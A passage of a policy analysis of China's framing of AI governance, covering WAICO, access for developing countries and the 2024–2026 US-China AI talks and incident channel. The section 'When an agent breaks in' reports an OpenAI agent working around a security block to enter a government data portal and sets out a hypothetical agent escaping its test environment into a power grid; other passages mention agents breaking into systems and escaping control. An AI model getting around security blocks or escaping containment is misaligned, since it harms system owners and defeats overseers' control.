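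WAICO is poorly placed to do more. SESEC's account of the agreement mentions no power to inspect laboratories, test models or delay a release. The United States is not a member, so WAICO has no authority over the companies with the strongest models, and the leading Chinese developers already answer to Beijing. In Venice in 2024, Andrew Yao and other scientists proposed a far stronger international body than WAICO, one that would verify how countries apply safety standards.

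### What Xi promised

The day after the signing, Xi announced three commitments to developing countries for the next five years:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs
- centers for applying AI, developed with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the main regional bodies of Africa, the Arab world, Southeast Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

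The 5,000 training places, spread over five years and roughly 130 developing countries, come to fewer than eight per country per year. That could still help a small ministry with no AI specialists, and better storm warnings can save lives. But Xi announced no budget, chips or data centers, and a shortage of computing power is one of the main things holding poorer countries back.

All three commitments come from China, not WAICO, and Xi didn't make membership a condition. That supports Blablová's description of WAICO as mostly a "container" for work that China was already doing with individual countries.

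### Why unequal access counts as a danger

Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries missed out. The word "new" implies an earlier injustice, and many listeners in Africa and Asia would have thought of colonialism and of an industrial revolution that enriched other people. If AI is as important as steam power, a country without it risks lasting poverty and dependence on foreigners, and a government that withholds it is causing harm.

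Blablová writes that WAICO presents safe and well-governed AI largely as a matter of giving capabilities to countries that lack them. American officials who restrict chip sales see the restrictions as a safeguard, but in the Chinese account they are one of the dangers that governance should remove. A Chinese institute quoted in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two diverging paths, an open and inclusive one based on WAICO and an American one based on export controls.

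The United States has supplied some of the evidence for this argument, and officials in countries such as Kenya or Indonesia could conclude without Chinese propaganda that American AI might become unavailable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including many poor ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May. According to CEIAS, the United States also briefly required export licenses for foreign access to Anthropic's models.

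The opposing argument, about proliferation, is that the more people have a model that can break into power grids, the more likely it is that one of them will use it that way. Both arguments can be right about different systems. Sharing a flood-warning system widely makes people safer, while sharing a very good hacking tool probably doesn't. General-purpose models are the hard cases because they can have both useful and dangerous abilities, and a country that receives one for medical advice also receives its ability to hack.

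China's draft export controls of October 2026 show that it accepts part of the proliferation argument when its own technology is involved. That month, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said every country had a right to "basic" capacity for developing AI independently, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*. The word "basic" lets China support equal rights while keeping its most advanced technology at home.

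China would also gain the most if other governments accepted the whole argument, since the American chip controls mainly target China. China and Zambia both complain about access, but China wants to buy the world's best chips, while Zambia needs electricity, data centers and trained staff.

### Fairness, influence or a way around Western groups?

In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University defends the official explanation, saying that China's concern about the digital divide is genuine and that it is far-fetched to see technical assistance as a way to impose Chinese values. Xue advises the State Council, so he is not a neutral source. But the idea also has support outside China. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the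 signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Before WAICO existed, a *Nature* editorial quoted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) urged governments to support it.

Another expert in the Eco-Business article, identified as Hao, expects AI cooperation to become a "more knowledge-intensive phase of the Belt and Road". WAICO's matching platform is the best evidence for this commercial reading. China is by far the strongest AI producer among the members, so matching supply with demand will often mean finding customers for Chinese companies. Basu adds that Huawei already holds critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. However, China may gain more influence than profit. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis,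 points out in the CEIAS collection that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model anyone can download. Profits would have to come from cloud services, networks and hardware.

A third explanation is that China wants to move rule-making away from groups where Western governments set the agenda. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, but oriented toward developing countries. The Partnership is tied to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and it was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes in 2024. A country can reasonably resist rules that others wrote without it. But Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China prefers state-run UN processes to those that also include companies and civil society because state-run processes leave governments freer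 to control information.

Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions that members then take to the UN. If all 38 members voted together, they would have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, which is useful but far from a majority. They have no record of doing so on AI yet. A body that depends on Chinese money will also find it hard to disagree with China, but little is known about who will pay for WAICO.

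The international texts themselves give extreme risk less space as China's role in drafting them grows:

| Text | China's role | Access for poorer countries | Extreme risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | One of 28 countries that signed | Included, but secondary | Central, with explicit mention of catastrophic harm |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Main sponsor | Main subject | Not a main subject |
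| Action Plan, 2025 | Sole author | A major theme | AI safety is one of several subjects |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Initiator and host | First priority | Mitigating risk is an aim, but not one of the three priorities |

Beijing does discuss extreme risk in its domestic guidance and with Washington. Senegal and Laos are not training frontier models, so a text for them would naturally say more about access. But the pattern makes it hard to describe WAICO as China's answer to the danger of runaway AI. The fairness and influence explanations both fit the evidence better, and both could be true, since a country can gain influence by offering people something they want.

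### How developing countries have responded

Some leaders are enthusiastic about WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI. Kazakhstan sent its AI minister to sign, Indonesia sent its top economic minister, and Togo later sent its minister of digital transformation, according to Fudan University (2026). These choices suggest the three governments see WAICO mainly as a source of economic and technical help.

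Many other countries have not joined. Representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the Shanghai conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), but only 29 countries signed. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India, which hosted its own AI summit in February 2026, decided to stay out. Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia were not on the August list either. Nor was Singapore, whose national AI program had built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, so governments can evidently use Chinese AI without joining a Chinese organization.

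Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or its proposed institutions. Some have since signed the WAICO agreement, but this is weak evidence of support because the agreement appears to require little of members. His broader point has held up better. He thinks developing countries want to work with China, Europe and the United States at the same time, and that many see value in human-rights safeguards as well as in state control. Kenya, for example, was a founding member of the American-led network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and of WAICO less than two years later.

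## How have these framings shaped talks with the United States?

Because the United States isn't in WAICO, the Chinese and American governments have to deal with each other directly on AI. They have held two formal rounds of talks, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and reportedly planned a third for November 27, 2026. In Geneva the delegations disagreed about what the meeting was for. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but had not said publicly what counts as one.

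### Geneva, 2024

The talks came out of President Biden's meeting with Xi in San Francisco in 2023. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that when the delegations met on May 14, 2024, Washington sent technical experts who outlined the most serious shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about US limits on chips. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so he knows the American side well, but his is one side's account. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) gives a very similar account and adds that the two sides "expected to have different conversations". A chronology that Chinese state television published in October 2026 says the delegations discussed technological risks and global governance, and doesn't mention chips.

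Part of the mismatch may come from the word *anquan*, which covers a secure supply of chips as well as AI safety. A Chinese diplomat who raised export controls at a meeting on AI risk could therefore believe he was still on topic, while the Americans thought he had changed the subject. A simpler explanation is that China wanted chips and used the meeting to ask for them. China would have made the same complaint in either case, so the Geneva talks don't show which explanation is right.

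In May 2024 China had no counterpart to the American safety institute to send, so Beijing's decision to send diplomats is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem.

Observers disagree about whether the Geneva talks achieved anything. Singer thinks they produced no meaningful progress. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with the understanding on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached that November. That is probably too much credit, since the talks had apparently not covered nuclear decisions.

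### The pause and the Mythos scare

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for more than two years. By early 2026, Chinese experts were asking for new talks. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from public release to keep it from hackers, made the request more urgent. Singer wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. An essay from CICIR, a Beijing think tank, cited Mythos to show how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing.

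Mythos made American officials worry that criminals would get a model like it. Chinese officials had the additional worry that an American company already had such a model and China did not.

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent called it one of the visit's three most important achievements and said it was meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader purpose, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would "check brakes before setting off". The line about brakes is a version of Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's comparison of AI to a car. On May 19 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together on "the development and governance of AI", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote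 AI governance*.

The American description of the talks covers only third parties, while the Chinese one puts development first, so Beijing can bring up access to technology without going off topic. The two governments were able to agree to talks without settling this difference because the May announcement gave no agenda.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. When asked about the talks on September 7, a Chinese official said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to the state news site China.com.cn.

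### New York and Washington, September 2026

The second round took place on the evening of September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, took part for the United States. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to a Deutsche Welle report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

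China's Commerce Ministry called the 2026 talks the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Chinese state television counts the 2024 Geneva talks as the first. Both can be right, since diplomats ran China's side in 2024 and economic officials ran it in 2026.

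The move to the trade channel has advantages. He Lifeng is a vice premier, with far more authority over ministries than the Foreign Ministry has, and the channel already meets regularly. The two delegations were also better matched this time. However, the published accounts name only economic and trade officials, and it is unclear whether anyone present could discuss how to test a model.

The disadvantage is that the AI talks shared a meeting with tariff cuts and investment rules, where officials routinely trade concessions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy had suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings, to improve the atmosphere. McGuire also wanted to keep export controls out of the dialogue, because he thought China would use the dialogue to get the controls relaxed. Keeping the subjects apart is harder when the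 same officials handle both.

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. The leaders agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", hold its next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

It isn't clear how much of that channel existed by the end of the year. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in early October that he understood it was already operating. But on November 10 Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix reported it as something Washington hoped to build with China (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). Perhaps officials had exchanged contact details but had not agreed on rules.

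### What to call it and what to cover

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua called them a "dialogue on artificial intelligence". The American name was only days old; in New York, Bessent had still spoken of a dialogue on AI. On September 29 Trump ordered the US government to use the new term and stop recognizing the old one. China's Foreign Ministry respects the American wording but has gone no further, and Phoenix kept the term in quotation marks even when reporting Bessent's own plans.

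Using different terms does little harm as long as each side writes its own summary. A joint text would be harder to write, because scientists in both countries already use "superintelligence" in its narrower sense. If the two governments promised to report "super intelligence" incidents, a lawyer could argue that an ordinary coding agent hacking a bank didn't count. China may also want to avoid a word that makes superintelligence sound like a shared goal, though its officials haven't given that as a reason.

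The disagreement over scope matters more. On October 23 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States should work together to develop AI as well as govern it, and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Guarding against risks was only part of what he wanted. Washington restricts the chips that joint development would need, and Trump rejected global regulation at the APEC summit four weeks after Wang's remarks.

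In May, Bessent had talked about terrorists and criminals getting hold of models, but by November his description of the talks also covered the models that American and Chinese companies build. Speaking in New York on November 10, he said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two sides exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

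The most likely reason is that summer's incidents. American companies' agents had broken into other organizations' systems with no criminal involved, so an agreement about non-state actors would not have covered the kind of accident then in the news. Singer and several Chinese experts had already recommended talks on testing in May, but it is hard to tell whether anyone in the Treasury paid attention to them.

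### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 (Michelle Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi asked for coordination on AI's safety risks. Trump wanted more cooperation in agriculture, energy and AI, according to a summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Bessent later described an understanding on military decisions, but no written statement confirms it. Neither government published anything new about the incident channel.

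The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was separate from the dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on November 27, and that the two teams were still working out its agenda and participants within the trade mechanism. A November 24 column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. No public account of a November 27 meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so the round may have taken place quietly, been postponed or changed form.

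| Meeting | Who took part | Formal AI round? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | American technical experts, Chinese diplomats | Yes | Little agreement on what to discuss |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | No | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| New York, September 20, 2026 | Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng | Yes | American proposal for mutual alerts |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | No | Agreement on regular talks and an incident channel |
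| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi | No | No published detail on the channel |
| November 27, 2026 | Not announced | Planned | Unknown |

### What Chinese advisers want on the agenda

Chinese experts published several proposals around Trump's visit in May. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua critic of the race narrative, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended focusing on narrow subjects where both countries clearly share the risk. Her examples include technical exchanges on model testing, exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI accident, and a way to report incidents. She also wanted the two sides to discuss terminology, and the dispute over "super intelligence" has made that discussion more useful.

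Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more ambitious. He would expand the 2024 nuclear understanding to include other nuclear powers and detailed red lines. Outside the military field, he wants the two countries to assess risks that cross borders, such as agents that escape control, and to discuss AI's effect on jobs. Officials could talk about youth unemployment without revealing anything about their models, so it might be an easy way to start, though it would do little about the dangers that led the two sides to resume talks.

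Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange information on incidents and testing as equals. She would limit the talks to high-risk subjects, including cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, autonomous systems that escape control, and threats to critical infrastructure. She also insists that developing countries have a voice, so that governance isn't left to a few technological powers.

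The CICIR essay, by contrast, argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world toward effective rules, which would make them something like the club that Cai fears. It warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The essay presents cooperation on AI as part of "constructive strategic stability", a phrase that both leaders have since used to describe the whole relationship. The phrase makes the proposal politically safer in Beijing, because an official can support talks on runaway AI as a way of carrying out Xi's policy toward Washington.

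None of these proposals includes slowing AI development, and some prominent advisers oppose it outright. At a forum in Hong Kong, after Amodei and Altman published new appeals for a slowdown on November 30, the computer scientist Gao Wen said that "development is above everything". DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, also quotes Xue Lan, who thinks AI has already begun to improve itself but would rather monitor models' behavior than slow the work. The same experts favored cooperation with the United States on safety. American negotiators who want a mutual slowdown would therefore find little support even among the Chinese experts most willing to talk.

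### When an agent breaks in

As of November 17, the Chinese and US governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose an American company is training an agent on hacking tasks, and the agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a power company in Guangdong. Over three days, it copies a staff list, then copies plans of the grid, and then reaches computers that control the electricity supply. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. According to Chinese state television, an OpenAI agent collecting health data in Australia in June 2026 ran into a security block, worked out a way around it and entered a government data portal. OpenAI apologized publicly in late September.

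Whoever notices first has to raise the alert. That could be the American developer, which has the agent's logs, or the power company, which sees an intruder but doesn't know who or what it is. The developer would have to tell an American agency, which would pass the warning to a Chinese one. On the Chinese side, the national cyber emergency center would know best how to respond, but trade officials are in charge of the dialogue. Beijing could lose hours if the message goes to the wrong office.

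A useful message would name the model, say when the intrusion began and which systems the agent entered, explain how to recognize its activity, and say whether the company has stopped it. It would also say that nobody in the US government ordered the attack. This denial matters most for preventing a crisis, but it is also the hardest part to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The developer's logs could support the denial, but they would also show China how the agent got in, and perhaps what else it could do.

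The two governments have described the threshold in at least three ways. Whether an alert goes out on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday depends on which of them applies:

| What the agent has done | Threat to national security (Bessent, September) | Serious incident (Bessent, November) | AI-related incident (Xinhua) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied a staff list | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
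| Copied plans of the grid | Arguably | Probably | Yes |
| Reached the control computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Another problem with the national security test is that the American official has to judge what threatens *China's* security. Chinese officials rank political content among the most serious threats. If an American agent flooded Chinese social media with deepfakes of Party leaders, Beijing could consider that more serious than the theft of the staff list, while Washington might not think it had to report it.

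A single threshold also works badly when incidents vary a lot. Suppose American agents enter Chinese systems without permission 400 times a year, and 380 of these intrusions are trivial, 18 reach sensitive data and 2 reach controls. If the United States has to report every intrusion, China receives more than one alert a day and its officials soon stop reading them carefully. If it reports only the worst, China hears about the 2 that reached controls but not the 18 that reached sensitive data. A graded system could put the 380 in a monthly summary, require a warning within a day for the 18, and send the 2 immediately to senior officials. China could build on TC260's existing guidelines for grading AI incidents.

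The case is harder with the countries reversed. Suppose a copy of Moonshot's Kimi hacks into a bank in Ohio. Because Moonshot published the weights, somebody else is running the model, and the company has no logs and may learn of the attack from the news. EconoTimes describes the channel as covering each side's own models. Read literally, that would make Beijing responsible for every copy of every Chinese open model in the world. It would make more sense for the country where the operator or server is located to have the first duty to act, since its government can order someone to turn the machine off. The developer's country could then help by explaining how the model works.

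Gong Ke, another speaker in Hong Kong, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Requiring reports at home would help the channel more than a faster connection between capitals, because neither government can pass on incidents it doesn't know about. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested something like the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a link for encrypted written messages. Text would suit AI incidents too, because engineers need details such as lists of compromised computers in writing.

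### Will Beijing negotiate in good faith?

McGuire thinks China worries much more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He cites what happened in Geneva and China's record on arms control, where he says it rarely accepts serious limits and often ignores the ones it has accepted. He adds that Washington and Moscow reached no substantive nuclear agreements until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened them both, a kind of scare Chinese leaders have never had. The hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within a year of the crisis.

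He proposes a dialogue limited to safety, combined with "maximum pressure". The United States would close the loopholes in its chip controls and extend its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would accept limits on its own AI in return. It would comply because it expected the United States to detect any cheating with its more advanced models.

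That last step is hard to reconcile with McGuire's claim that nobody could verify an agreement today. He doesn't explain how a better American model would reveal what a Chinese laboratory was training. More pressure could also make Beijing less willing to sign. McGuire himself cites Chinese military strategists who see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and a larger American lead would make any American proposal look more like an attempt to do so. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up, so rivals can reach an agreement without a large gap between them.

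Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a much more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The talks would help by spreading good methods, particularly for testing whether a model can design new pathogens or escape its operator's control. Some of these methods would also make models more capable. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

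Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust. American officials can't check a Chinese claim to be testing for some danger, but after a few hours of technical questions they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought about it. That knowledge would make each side less likely to assume that the other is racing recklessly. But China could send impressive experts to a meeting while its companies did very little testing. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous.

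The two disagree less than their titles suggest. McGuire accepts a dialogue on safety, and Sheehan would walk away if China came only to bargain. McGuire, Sheehan and Singer all reject "chips for safety", an exchange in which Washington would relax its export controls and Beijing would promise to make its AI safer. Sheehan gives the most practical reason, which is that AI safety needs constant work on changing problems, and a government that does this work only as a concession will do it badly. It would also be much harder for Beijing to prove that it had made its AI safer than for Washington to confirm that it had delivered the chips.

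Events since May support Sheehan a little more than McGuire. China agreed to an incident channel without any announced concession on chips in return, which a government interested only in chips would have had less reason to do. But a channel without thresholds requires Beijing to give up almost nothing. Better evidence is that Chinese regulators have written rules for AI agents and begun work on a mandatory standard because of risks they see for themselves. Talks about testing can build on that work now. McGuire's doubts would matter much more if the two governments tried to agree on a limit that required sacrifice, such as a pause in training.

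The makeup of the next Chinese delegation would help test McGuire's view. If it included people from Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT who could explain how they look for deception in a model, the Americans could have the conversation they wanted in Geneva. If it was again made up of officials who mainly wanted to discuss export controls, that would suggest McGuire was right.

### Framing, chips, the gap and the summits

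Framing is only one of several influences on these talks, and it probably had little effect on their timing. The summits explain the timing better, since every public step forward in 2026 came at or just before a meeting between Trump and Xi. The New York round, for example, took place after four months of delay, three days before Xi's state visit began. Both leaders also had other reasons to want the meetings. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, he was asking China to buy more from American farmers, and a trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027. A new US-China trade board held its first meeting by video on November 13, when the AI channel still had no published rules.

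The narrowing gap between Chinese and American models helps explain why each side was willing to talk. Bessent said Washington could hold talks because it was ahead. Chinese officials had more reason to talk after Mythos showed what an American company could do and Chinese models began to approach the same abilities. These changes would have mattered even if both governments had described AI in the same way.

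Much of the friction comes from chip restrictions. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China, an overlap Chinese negotiators would notice however they understood *anquan*. The dispute didn't stop the summit. Asked on November 16 whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman criticized "closed and exclusive" circles and said the two sides were still in touch, according to China News Service.

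Framing has most influenced what the two sides think they are discussing. It helps explain why Beijing keeps adding development and global rules to an agenda that Washington wants to limit to risk, and why Chinese commentators make respect a condition of cooperation. Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* suggests starting with model testing and cybercrime, which are close to Bessent's subjects, but only after a long complaint that Washington refuses to treat China as an equal. These differences haven't prevented broad promises, but they will be harder to avoid when officials have to write the rules for the incident channel, because a chip deal or a date for the next summit can't settle questions such as whether Washington must report a deepfake of a Party leader as an incident.
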